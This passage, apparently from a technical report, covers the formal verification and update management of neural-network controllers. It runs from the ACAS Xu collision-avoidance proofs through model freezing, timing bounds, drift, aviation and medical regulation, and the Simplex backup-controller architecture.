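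Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, for its values before and after the ReLU function. At first it doesn't enforce the ReLU relationship between them, which leaves only linear equations and inequalities that the standard simplex algorithm can solve. In the example, it might try *x* = 0 with *h*₁ = 2.5 and *h*₂ = 0, which gives *u* = 1.5. But *h*₁ should be 1 when *x* is 0, so the solver corrects it. This pushes *u* out of the required range, so the solver adjusts another variable. It considers a neuron's active and inactive cases separately only if such corrections keep failing for that neuron.

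In the experiments, many neurons never needed this split. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. A solver can take minutes on one network and days on another of the same size.

### From a table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS Xu used an optimisation method to score five advisories in each of 120 million situations. The advisories are weak turns to the left or right at 1.5° per second, strong turns to the left or right at 3° per second, and "clear of conflict", which means no turn. Seven quantities describe a situation: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its relative heading, both speeds, the time until the aircraft are at about the same altitude, and the previous advisory. The drone normally looks up a new advisory every second.

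The full table was too large for the computers that drones carry. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network to reproduce the table's scores. Training with ordinary squared error preserved only 72–74% of the turn advisories, because the best two scores are often close and a small error can swap their order. The researchers therefore penalised errors more heavily when they made the best advisory look worse or another look better, which raised the figure to 90–94%. Across all situations, the network's best advisory differed from the table's in 2.07% of cases.

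In about 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network did slightly better than the lookup table it was trained to imitate. The estimated probability of a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, was 1.27 per 10,000 encounters with the network and 1.55 with the table. Julian and colleagues think the network did better because its output varies smoothly between situations, whereas the table uses the nearest stored situation and can react late. The simulations concentrated on near misses, so the result may not hold for ordinary air traffic. The network was about 100 times slower than the table, but at 0.32 ms per answer it was still much faster than needed.

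Later researchers used 45 separate networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time to equal altitude. This leaves each network with five inputs, which feed six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The drone runs only one network at a time, and proof is much easier for these small networks than for a single large one.

Published sizes for the table and the networks vary widely. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance* (Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues) gives 2 GB for the table and 5 MB for the networks. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour and colleagues, 2021) gives 4 GB and 150 MB.

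| Size | What it refers to | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of GB | Table as first calculated | Julian and colleagues |
| Over 2 GB | Table after removing situations where scores change little | Julian and colleagues |
| 3.23 GB | Uncompressed data read by a compression program | Julian and colleagues |
| 4 GB | Table for a current ACAS Xu implementation | Damour and colleagues |
| 5 MB | Weights of the single network, saved as text | Julian and colleagues |
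| 2.4 MB | The same weights in memory | Julian and colleagues |
| 150 MB | The 45 networks | Damour and colleagues |

The 3 MB that also appears in accounts of ACAS Xu is the 2.4 MB figure rounded up. Each of the 45 networks has 13,305 weights and other learned numbers, which makes 598,725 in total, almost the same as the 600,000 in the single network. At four bytes per number, the 45 networks together and the single network each take up about 2.4 MB. The 150 MB figure is more than 60 times as large, so it either includes something besides the weights or is a mistake.

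### Proofs about single decisions

Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties of the 45 networks and proved several of them. For example, they proved that a network always advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never does so when the intruder is close and on a collision course. They also proved that, for certain inputs, small changes to the sensor readings would not change the advisory. This was a large advance, because earlier exact tools had handled only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. The ten properties became a standard test for proof tools.

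Each of these properties concerns one decision at one moment. A network could order a turn every time an intruder approaches and still cause a collision by alternating between left and right. Damour and colleagues add that the ten properties have no explicit link to the system's official standard, and they don't consider the properties enough for certification.

### Proofs about whole encounters

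A proof that two aircraft stay apart has to include their motion as well as the network. It starts with a set of possible positions, calculates every advisory the network could give there, works out where each would take the aircraft, and repeats this for each later decision.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues did this for ten encounters between aircraft at the same altitude, using the five networks for that case. In each encounter, the drone could start anywhere in an area of 10,000 by 400 feet. Two proof tools confirmed that it stayed safe in all ten. One took an average of 172 seconds per encounter and the other 39 hours. The proofs assumed that both aircraft kept a constant speed and that the intruder flew straight. The ten cases cover only a small part of the possible encounters.

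Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, looked for collisions across the whole range of speeds and angles by working backwards:

1. They divided all the collision states, in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other, into small cells.
2. For each cell, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under each advisory.
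3. They rounded those earlier states to a grid and ran the network on them, keeping only the states from which it would have given that advisory.
4. They repeated the process until no earlier states remained, or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart.

If no earlier states remain for any cell, the system with rounded inputs is safe. If a path leads back to 10 nautical miles, this system can start from a safe distance and still collide. Bak and Tran made the grid finer until they found starting positions from which the original networks, without rounding, also led to a collision. They assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight, so real conditions would be harder. With tighter limits on the drone's speed, they proved the rounded system safe.

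The positive and negative results are consistent because the ten encounters did not include the situations in which the networks failed. Bak and Tran found the collisions even though a network of this kind had done better than the table in 1.5 million simulated encounters.

### Keeping the table where the network fails

Damour and colleagues found a way to use the networks without trusting them everywhere. They treat the table as the specification and keep the part of it that covers the situations where the network might disagree. The method has five steps:

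1. Divide the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring entries in the table.
2. List the advisories that the table gives at the corners of each box.
3. Use DeepPoly, a fast tool that works with linear bounds, to find which advisories the network could choose anywhere in the box.
4. Where the bounds are too loose to decide, use Reluplex or another exact solver called Planet.
5. Store every box where the proof fails, together with its table entries. In flight, a simple check sends the drone to the stored entries whenever it is in one of these boxes, and to the network otherwise.

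The condition for using the network is *N*(*b*) ⊆ *T*(*b*), where *N*(*b*) is the set of advisories the network can give in box *b* and *T*(*b*) is the set the table gives there. The table gave only one advisory in 87% of boxes, so the network has to match it there. In the other boxes, the network's boundary between two advisories can be in a slightly different place from the table's.

For each of three network designs, DeepPoly took about 15 minutes to go through the 304,000 boxes, and the exact solvers needed another 48 to 63 hours for the ones it couldn't resolve. Most of the difficult boxes were in areas where the system orders a turn, because the scores of competing advisories are close there, and these are also the areas where a wrong answer matters most.

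The networks from the earlier research needed 974 kB of stored boxes, while two new designs needed 4.1 and 4.0 kB. At 24 bytes per box, the earlier networks had about 40,600 failed boxes, or 13% of the total, and each new design had about 170. One of the new designs has the same number and size of layers as the earlier networks, so the improvement didn't come from a larger network. Damour and colleagues trained on every entry in the table and deliberately let the network memorise it. Memorising the training data is normally bad practice, but here the table contains every answer the network has to reproduce. The earlier networks may also have copied a different version of the table.

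The hybrid keeps most of the memory saving and is almost as predictable as the table. It also makes a poor network easy to recognise, because more boxes fail. A fault in the network can no longer affect the boxes where it would matter, as long as the check that selects between the network and the table works.

### What the fixed speeds left out

The 304,000 boxes cover only one pair of speeds, 438 feet per second for the drone and 414 for the intruder. Damour and colleagues chose these speeds because they are usually the worst case and slower aircraft mostly get similar advisories. Neither reason holds in every case, so the proof doesn't extend to other speeds. If the drone slows to 300 feet per second, for example, the stored boxes don't show where the network goes wrong.

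Including all speeds would take about 36.8 billion boxes, or 121,000 times as many. At the same rate and on the same hardware, the fast method would need about three and a half years, and the exact solvers would need between 660 and 870 years. The boxes are independent, so a thousand such machines could finish the exact part in eight to ten months. The job is therefore possible but needs a lot of computing, though better tools have probably reduced the amount since 2021. These boxes would still leave out aircraft at different altitudes.

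Storage could be a bigger problem. A box with five dimensions takes 40 bytes instead of 24. If the same share of boxes failed, a new design would need about 0.8 GB of stored boxes, hundreds of times the size of the networks. The earlier networks would need nearly 200 GB, far more than the table they were meant to replace. The real share could be higher or lower, and merging neighbouring boxes could save space, but a hybrid that is tiny at one pair of speeds may be much larger when it covers all of them.

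A developer today could also use the networks only at the speeds covered by the proof and use the full table at other speeds. This would be safe but would save no memory, which was the reason for using networks.

### When the specification is wrong

Proving that a network matches its table shows that the network is safe only if the table is safe. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked the related table for crewed aircraft, which contains advisories for pilots to climb or descend. They worked out mathematically which advisories were safe in each situation and compared these with the table at all 648,591,384,375 of its points. Assuming that the pilot takes three seconds to react, the table's advisory was potentially unsafe at about 2.3% of the points, although a better one existed.

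A second comparison, which assumed that the pilot reacts at once, gave a similar figure of 2.4%. In one of its cases, an aircraft was climbing and would have passed safely through the intruder's altitude, but the table advised it not to climb. That put it on course for a near collision about 20 seconds later. The cause was a poor estimate of when the two aircraft would meet, which the developers began to correct. A network that copied that table perfectly would have passed Damour and colleagues' test and given the same bad advice.

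Neither percentage is an accident rate, because Jeannin and colleagues assumed that both aircraft fly straight and that the pilot follows the first advisory forever. The real system can correct its advisory a second later, so many of the counterexamples would not lead to an accident.

Engineers can avoid relying on the table by using the laws of motion to prove that the network is safe. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, tried this on a simplified system that gives vertical advisories. They counted an advisory as wrong only if it could make a collision unavoidable when another advisory would have kept the aircraft safe, and they allowed for a correction one second later. Reluplex completed 42,032 queries in 11 hours and found counterexamples in 3,957 of them, or about 9.4%.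 Each query covered a small range of situations, and a single unsafe point in that range was enough to produce a counterexample, so the share of situations that are unsafe could be far below 9.4%. This kind of specification is independent of the teacher's mistakes, but it requires an accurate mathematical description of how the machine moves.

### Rounding errors

Reluplex and most similar tools analyze the network as if its arithmetic had unlimited precision, but the drone's computer rounds every result. A standard 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits, so if two advisories have scores of 0.5000001 and 0.5000000, rounding can change which one is chosen. The proof doesn't cover this rounding. The tools themselves also often round, to run faster.

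In eight of the ten encounters, the two tools' simulations agreed almost perfectly. In the other two, they sometimes gave different advisories at the same step. When the intruder approached from directly behind, the drone's sideways position differed between the tools by 243 feet on average and by up to about 1,100 feet. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suggest small differences in how the tools calculate motion as a likely cause. An aircraft directly behind gives little reason to prefer left or right, so a tiny error can decide the turn. Both turns were safe here, but they might not be in other cases.

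Developers can allow for rounding by proving that the best advisory always leads by more than rounding could erase. If rounding can change any score by at most 0.00001, a lead of more than 0.00002 is enough. Developers can also round the inputs to a fixed grid, as Bak and Tran did, and run the network on every grid point using the same software and chip as the drone. The check then includes the drone's own arithmetic, but the number of grid points grows quickly with the number of inputs.

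### Why camera images are harder

ACAS Xu is unusually well suited to proof. It has only a few inputs, each with a clear physical meaning, and a table that gives an answer for every situation. By contrast, even a 100-by-100-pixel greyscale camera image has 10,000 inputs and about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible values. More importantly, nobody has a table or formula that gives the correct steering angle for each image.

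Proof tools can handle some networks that process images. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, which developers have long used to process images. A developer can then try to prove that changing each pixel of a given image by a small amount won't change the output. Such a proof is useful against sensor noise, but it covers only images very similar to the given one and doesn't show that the original output was right.

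A general model can't substitute for the table in this kind of proof. Damour and colleagues' table contains an answer for every corner of every box, and its developers had already studied those answers. A vision-language model produces answers only for the images it is given, and those answers may be wrong. Proving that a student model agrees with it over a whole region would also require bounds on the large model, which distillation was meant to avoid. In practice, developers can prove properties of a small controller that receives distances and speeds, but they need other evidence for the perception system that measures them.

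### Faster tools

Newer tools combine the linear bounds from the two-neuron example with repeated splitting. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply one of the leading tools, alpha-beta-CROWN, to control problems. The alpha refers to adjustable slopes like the *α* above, which the software tunes to get the tightest bounds. If the bounds still don't settle a question, the software splits the input region and tries again on each piece. A graphics processor can work on tens of thousands of pieces at once, an advantage that older exact solvers mostly lack.

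Engineers can also give the tool the controller and the machine's equations of motion as one combined formula to prove properties of the closed loop. A common approach uses a Lyapunov function *V*, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If *V* falls at every step, the machine keeps getting closer to the target.

Suppose, to simplify greatly, that each degree of steering moves the lane-keeping car 0.1 m towards the centre per cycle, so that the next offset is *x* − 0.1*u*, and let *V* = *x*². From 2 m, the car moves to 1.9 m and *V* falls from 4 to 3.61. From 0.5 m, it moves to 0.45 m and *V* falls from 0.25 to 0.2025. The tool would have to prove that *V* falls for every *x* from −2 to 2 except in a tiny region around zero, where almost no offset is left to remove.

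The answer can be "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". An unknown result means that the tool ran out of time or its bounds were too loose, so the controller may still be safe. Li, Zhong and colleagues also describe training a controller and its Lyapunov function together, with the calculated bounds as part of the loss. This extends the idea of training a student so that its behavior is easier to prove. The software can represent a transformer, the type of network behind most general models, but it may not be able to prove anything useful about one with billions of weights.

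### Repairing a controller that fails

Until recently, a developer whose controller failed verification usually had to retrain it and start again. Retraining can fix one fault and introduce others, because it changes the network's behaviour everywhere. Blocking only the last action before an accident often comes too late, because the decisive mistake may have come several seconds earlier. Bastani and colleagues could fix their decision tree for simplified Pong by hand because it had only 31 nodes.

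Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, describe ReachECO, an automatic method for controllers that divide the input space into cells and always take the same action within a cell. ReachECO follows all possible states forward until some could become unsafe. It then searches for a different action that would avoid the danger. If none exists at that step, it goes back one step and searches again. Finally, it combines the changes so that no cell needs two different actions, and repeats the proof.

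In one test, a simulated car had no failures in 1,000 runs, but the proof showed a possible failure after three time steps. By the rule of three, 1,000 clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%. ReachECO produced a controller that passed the proof in 42 seconds by changing the action in 39 cells, several of which the test runs had almost never reached. The original fault may have been rare but real, or the calculation may have been too cautious, but in either case the developer has a proof for the new controller.

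In another test, a car had to follow a slower one without hitting it. Some methods received a precise description of the states from which a crash is unavoidable, and others received only the definition of a crash. Retraining with NCubeV and STLGym used ordinary ReLU networks, so the comparison isn't exact.

| Method | Knew when a crash was unavoidable | Time | Behaviour changed | Proof succeeded |
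|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | 2 s | 8% | Yes |
| Retraining with BBReach | Yes | 25 s | 97% | Yes |
| Retraining with NCubeV | Yes | 1,760 s | 48% | Yes |
| ReachECO | No | 19 s | 13% | Yes |
| Retraining with STLGym | No | 47 s | 41% | No |

The repaired cells are similar to the boxes for which Damour and colleagues kept the table's answers, since both replace the learned answer only where the proof fails. But the collision-avoidance table already held the replacement answers, whereas ReachECO has to find them by searching future states. The search gets much slower when the decisive mistake lies many steps before the accident. Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO only on systems with few state variables, and they consider larger systems the main remaining challenge. Their controllers run as digital logic circuits without floating-point arithmetic, which removes the rounding problem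 inside the controller but excludes most existing neural networks.

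## Freezing the model and managing later changes

A proof or a test result applies to one version of a model on one kind of computer. To keep that evidence valid, the developer has to freeze the model's weights, the software that runs it, the chip, and the other tasks on that chip, because a change to any of these can alter the model's outputs or delay them.

### What has to stay fixed

| What to fix besides the weights | Example of a change | Possible effect |
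|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | 16-bit arithmetic replaces 32-bit | Close decisions flip, and answers usually come sooner |
| Compiler | A new version adds numbers in a different order | The last digits and the speed change |
| Run-time library | An update uses a different routine for one layer | The last digits and the speed change |
| Chip | A replacement part has less fast memory | Answers take longer, and rounding may differ |
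| Shared load | A new logging program runs on the same processor | Answers are the same but arrive late |
| Input preparation | A new camera driver resizes images differently | The network receives different numbers |

Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, a standard 16-bit floating-point number can represent only even whole numbers between 2,048 and 4,096. If a program adds 2,048 + 1 + 1 from left to right, each 1 is lost to rounding and the total is 2,048. If the compiler adds the two 1s first, the total is 2,050. A difference like this can change which action the controller chooses when two actions have almost equal scores.

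Some run-time libraries time several routines for each layer while building the program and keep the fastest, so two builds from the same weights can round numbers differently. A developer should therefore freeze the finished program file as well as the instructions for building it, and record the file's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that will almost certainly change if any part of the file does.

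### The same network on two paths

One experiment shows how much timing can vary while predictions hardly change. *When Correct Outputs Aren't Enough* (Swami, 2026), a trade-press article by a single independent researcher, describes running the image-recognition network MobileNetV2 in two ways on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small computer for robots and cameras. One used the graphics processor, 16-bit arithmetic and the TensorRT library. The other used the main processor, 32-bit arithmetic and the ONNX Runtime library.

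Swami ran the same 500 test images on both paths under several loads. Under the heaviest load, other programs kept the main processor 75% busy, filled half the memory, used the disk and maintained four Bluetooth connections.

| Time per answer | Graphics processor | Main processor |
|---|---|---|
| Average, no other load | about 10.6 ms | 14.5 ms |
| Average, main processor 75% busy | about 10.6 ms | 73.7 ms |
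| Average, heaviest load | about 10.6 ms | 104.0 ms |
| Slowest 1 in 100, heaviest load | 10.9 ms or more | 165.1 ms or more |

A machine that needs ten answers a second has a deadline of 100 ms for each answer. Swami emphasises the slowest 1% of answers, but the published graph shows response times on the main processor passing the deadline at the 75th percentile, so about one answer in four was late. A car at 30 m/s travels about 5 m in 165 ms.

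Accuracy tests would have missed the problem. Under load, the network's top prediction changed for less than 1% of images, and no option's probability changed by more than 0.025.

The paths differ in processor, library and precision, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Swami attributes most of the gap to the graphics processor's reserved share of memory traffic. This is plausible, but one author's test of one network on one board isn't enough to confirm it. The main processor's results are clearer evidence about the effect of load, because the average answer took seven times as long when the other programs were running, even though the weights, precision, library and chip stayed the same.

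Swami proposes that developers test how often the outputs change by more than a set amount under load, and whether the 99th percentile of answer times under load meets the deadline. This is a useful first check, but it is too weak for a safety-critical control loop. A model that gives ten answers a second could miss the deadline 360 times an hour and still pass the timing test.

### Finding the worst-case execution time

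Measurements show only the longest time that occurred during the test, so

longest measured time ≤ true worst case ≤ calculated upper bound

A safety argument needs an upper bound on the rate of late answers. Swami ran each path 5,000 times under each main load. If no answer on the graphics processor was late and the runs were independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3 in 5,000, which still allows up to 22 late answers an hour.

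An ordinary feedforward network is well suited to a calculated bound on its running time, because it does the same multiplications and additions for every input. A network with 20,000 weights needs about 20,000 multiply-and-add steps. If each step takes at most 10 clock cycles, including the time to fetch the weight, a 100 MHz chip needs at most about 200,000 cycles, or 2 ms.

The hard part is justifying the figure of 10 cycles. On a processor with several cores and shared memory, fetching one weight may take a few cycles or several hundred, depending on what the other programs are doing. Engineers who can't calculate the bound often take the longest measured time and add a safety margin chosen by judgement.

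They also have to allow for more urgent tasks that interrupt the network. For a single core with fixed priorities, the standard calculation is

*R* = *C* + Σⱼ ⌈*R*/*Tⱼ*⌉ · *Cⱼ*

*R* is the longest time until the answer is ready, and *C* is the network's own worst-case time. Each more urgent task *j* runs for up to *Cⱼ* once every *Tⱼ*. The brackets mean round up to a whole number. Since *R* appears on both sides, the engineer starts with *R* = *C* and repeats the calculation until the result stops changing.

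Suppose the network needs 30 ms and a sensor task takes 20 ms out of every 50 ms. The answer is ready after at most 30 + 20 = 50 ms. An update then adds an urgent logging task that takes 10 ms out of every 40 ms. In the worst case, the sensor task now runs twice and the logging task three times before the answer is ready, so the worst-case time *R* is 30 + 40 + 30 = 100 ms. This time has doubled although the logging task uses only a quarter of the processor and the model is unchanged. If the deadline is 80 ms, the loop can miss it.

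When freezing the model, the developer also has to freeze the other software on the chip, or at least fix how much of the processor and memory it can use. Giving the model its own core or chip costs more but removes most of the need to analyze how the other software affects it.

### What freezing gains

With a frozen release, every hour of driving adds to the evidence about the same model. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive an hour a day accumulates about 3.65 million hours in a year. If no car fails in a particular way in that time, the rule of three supports a rate for that failure below about one in 1.2 million hours. With a new model every month, each version gets only about 300,000 hours, enough to support a rate below about one in 100,000 hours. The same calculation applies to large models that developers retrain between releases, as Waymo does.

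Freezing also lets engineers reproduce a fault by feeding the recorded inputs to the same release. If the output matches the recording, they can study the model's decision in detail. If the output differs or comes at a different time, they should check the software and the load first.

Recording takes much less storage for a model with narrow inputs. Seven 32-bit numbers recorded 20 times a second take up 2 MB an hour, compared with 216 GB for uncompressed one-megapixel colour images at the same rate.

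### Drift

The machine and its surroundings change while the frozen model stays the same, a problem known as drift. The inputs can change, as when sensors age or a road authority introduces a new kind of lane marking. The right response can also change, as when worn tyres require earlier braking at the same speed.

Suppose a knock turns the lane-keeping car's camera by only 0.4°. If the controller steers one degree for every degree of apparent heading error, the effect is the same as the student's constant 0.4° steering error in the earlier example, which put the car 0.8 m from the lane centre. A frozen controller will repeat the mistake on every journey until someone recalibrates the camera. Automatic recalibration would help, but then part of the system changes in use, so the developer has to limit the correction and test the model across the full range of allowed corrections.

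Field evidence confirms that such shifts happen, but it is less informative about how often they make a frozen controller unsafe. Sensors drifted in Luo and colleagues' cooling trials, for example. Recall statistics are harder to interpret. Swami cites a 2025 study of AI-enabled medical devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which found 182 recall events affecting 60 devices, with 43% of the recalls occurring within a year of clearance. Such early recalls suggest many faults were present at release. But the count includes all kinds of faults, and recently cleared devices have had little time to develop late ones.

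EASA suggests that authorities ask how an operator will detect and manage data drift and falling performance after deployment, but gives no typical rate or threshold. The FAA expects developers to consider the conditions a learned model will meet throughout the product's life. If conditions later move outside those considered, the aircraft's continued operational safety programme must handle the change, as it would for conventional software.

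Detecting a gradual decline takes a lot of data. If a model's error rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, a monitor needs about 2,800 independent cases with known correct answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, assuming a 5% chance of a false alarm. In operation, the correct answer is often unknown, so the developer can have the original teacher, the general model, label recorded inputs each month outside the control loop and track how often the student agrees with it. However, the teacher may fail on the same new conditions as the student.

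### Known faults and shared faults

A known fault stays in service until the next release. Suppose a fault causes one accident per million hours, the fleet drives 10,000 hours a day, and a full release takes 90 days. The expected number of further accidents in that time is 0.9. A rushed release after 10 days would reduce the expected number to 0.1.

However, the rushed release may introduce another fault. If there is a 10% chance that the new model has a fault ten times as frequent as the original, and finding and fixing it takes another 90 days, the expected harm from that fault is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 accidents. This brings the total to 1.0, slightly worse than waiting. Narrowing the input region can be a better temporary measure, because the tested model stays in use but no longer runs in the conditions where it fails.

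Every copy in the fleet shares a fault in the model, so many cars can fail at the same time. If 10,000 cars each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of failing on any day, about ten will fail each day, and breakdown services can cope. If instead all 10,000 fail together on one day in 1,000, perhaps because of low winter sun on wet roads, the average is still ten a day, but 10,000 cars need help at once.

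A second copy of the same network in each car protects only against broken hardware, not against a fault in the network itself, because both copies will make the same mistake on the same input. If each car learned separately, their behaviour would vary more, but the developer would have to assess 10,000 different models. A shared model is also easier to fix, since one correction can repair the whole fleet.

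### Aviation rules

US and European aviation authorities are building their approach around models that don't change in flight. According to the FAA roadmap, systems that continue to learn in operation are still a research topic and may need new regulations, including active monitoring or repeated certification. Each new version of a learned model needs safety assurance, which limits how often a developer can update it, so the agency wants assurance methods that require less work for smaller revisions. An aircraft that already has a standard airworthiness certificate must be certified again before it can incorporate AI.

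EASA's March 2024 guidance, the second issue of its concept paper, covers machine learning that assists people or works with them. It describes its objectives as usable but not definitive. EASA accepted comments on the proposed third issue, which adds reinforcement learning, until 12 August 2026.

The agency began turning this guidance into rules in November 2025 with a proposal, NPA 2025-07. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and reinforcement learning will follow. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

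EASA's description of AI assurance includes configuration control, which means tracking exactly which version is in use. EASA also considers a model's behaviour inseparable from the data and learning process behind it. A developer who retrains a model on new data should therefore expect to provide new evidence about both the data and the model. The amount of evidence will depend on the safety risk.

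The industry standard that could supply the detailed procedure is still a draft. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the two standards bodies' joint committee, describes a first issue limited to supervised models that don't adapt in use. The first issue also excludes the two most critical of aviation's five assurance levels, which cover failures with hazardous or catastrophic effects. The draft treats a deployed model as software that is either qualified or not, although a qualified model may have recorded open problems. Under this approach, a retrained model is new software and has to qualify again.

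A student distilled from a teacher's recorded answers learns by supervised training, so it appears to fit the draft's scope even if the teacher learned by trial and error. The draft would still exclude it from a function as critical as preventing mid-air collisions if the safety assessment put that function above the permitted level. The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first SAE ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026, but the web page of EUROCAE's AI working group, *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026.

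### Approving medical updates in advance

The FDA can approve certain changes before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan as part of its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. The FDA first finalised its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 (Ropes & Gray, 2024), and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025).

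Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* divides such a plan into three parts: the planned modifications; the method for developing, validating and introducing them; and an assessment of their effects. The maker of an insulin controller, for example, might plan to retrain its network on data from more users. It would state in advance which data it will reserve for testing and how much time users' glucose may spend below 70 mg/dL. It would also consider whether results could improve on average but worsen for children.

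Even with a plan, some modifications require a new submission, and labelling and quality-system duties still apply, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. Retraining the same network on more data of the same kind is easier to specify in advance than adding a heart-rate sensor. If the plan's acceptance tests contain few cases of exercise or illness, a worse model could pass them and reach patients without another FDA review.

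### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also lets providers declare changes in advance. Under Article 43, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. For systems that keep learning, changes the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. An offline update to a frozen model counts as substantial if the provider didn't plan it in that assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

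Article 15 also requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. For example, a driving model that avoids a difficult junction will collect little data there and may not get better at handling it.

The Act's main duties for high-risk AI now start later than originally planned. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists directly, including safety components in some critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

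Most of the EU AI Act doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, but the EU's rules for those sectors have to take its technical requirements into account. Those requirements, including Article 15, are in Chapter III, Section 2, which is why EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to that section. Article 43 is in a different section, so a company that retrains an aircraft model will have to look to aviation law for the approval procedure.

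The table compares what the different texts require after retraining.

| Text | Status in October 2026 | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap | Strategy document | Safety assurance for every new version |
| EASA framework | Guidance and a proposed rule | Evidence in proportion to risk, with details for each area still to come |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft standard | The new model has to qualify as software |
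| FDA change control plan | Final guidance, in use | No new application if the authorised plan covers the change |
| EU AI Act | In force, with high-risk duties postponed | New assessment after a substantial modification |

### From fault report to release

Suppose a driver reports that a lane-keeping car came within 10 cm of the line on a long bend. The engineers retrieve the recording and the hash of the release, then replay the inputs on the same type of computer. The small model produces the same weak steering command, and the timing is normal. In simulation, the engineers find that the fault occurs at speeds above 27 m/s on bends with a radius between 500 and 600 m.

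The engineers first raise the minimum permitted radius to 600 m. The existing proofs about individual commands remain valid, because a property that holds for every input in a region also holds in any part of it. The engineers have to recalculate average test results for the new mix of conditions. They also have to test the new boundary, because the car will hand control back more often.

Next, they test the teacher in the same situations. If it also steers too weakly, they need a better teacher or a corrected set of answers. If the teacher steers strongly enough, they run another round of DAgger on these bends.

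Retraining can change commands anywhere in the input region, so the engineers compare the two versions across all of it. Say they can prove that the commands never differ by more than 0.2°, and an earlier proof limited the old model's steering to 1.25°. Then

|*u*ₙₑ𝓌| ≤ |*u*ₒₗ𝒹| + |*u*ₙₑ𝓌 − *u*ₒₗ𝒹| ≤ 1.25° + 0.2° = 1.45°

The new model meets a limit of 1.5° without a separate proof. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the car's position on the road, because a small constant difference in steering can add up over time. The engineers therefore have to run the closed-loop tests again.

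| Evidence for the old release | Can the engineers reuse it? |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Yes, if the car's task and conditions are the same |
| Simulator checks | Yes, where the checks covered the relevant bends and speeds |
| Test scenarios | Yes, with the new bends added, but they have to run them again |
| Proofs about commands | Only where the old margin exceeds the change |
| Closed-loop proofs and test results | No |
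| Worst-case execution time | Yes, if only the stored weights changed and the program does the same operations |
| Tests of a separate backstop | Yes, but they have to measure again how often it intervenes |
| Hours on the road | Only as background, since another model drove them |

The collision-avoidance proof at one pair of speeds took less than three days, so it can be repeated within a release cycle, whereas a million hours of driving can't be repeated for every update. Kresse and colleagues' method of changing individual cells reduces the work further, because commands in the other cells stay the same. The closed-loop analysis still has to include those other cells, because a car that takes a different action in the changed cell may reach them from new directions.

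The engineers then build the release, record its hash and measure its timing with all the car's other software running. They restore the old input region only if the new evidence covers it. They send the release to 1% of the fleet first and keep the previous version ready. If the 100 cars in that group each drive an hour a day for 30 days without a failure, the engineers can use the rule of three to exclude only failure rates above about one in 1,000 hours. This trial can catch a wrong file or an overloaded processor, but it is unlikely to reveal a fault that appears once in a million hours.

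## Switching to a simple backup controller

A release can pass every test and still contain a fault that appears once in a million hours. Developers can limit the harm from such faults by adding a backup controller, which takes over before the main controller can move the machine out of the safe region. The backup only has to keep the machine safe, not do the job well, so engineers can make it simple enough to verify.

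### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues developed the Simplex architecture, the best-known design of this kind. It has a capable but unverified main controller, a simple, verified backup controller, and a verified switch that chooses between them. On every cycle, the switch computes where the main controller's next command would take the machine. If the backup could still keep the machine safe from there, the command goes through. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

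Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two sorting programs. Engineers have proved that the slow one sorts correctly, but they can't prove it for the fast one. The fast program runs first and can only rearrange the list, not add, delete or alter items. A single pass through the list then checks whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list. Crenshaw (2008) also describes Simplex broadly, as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

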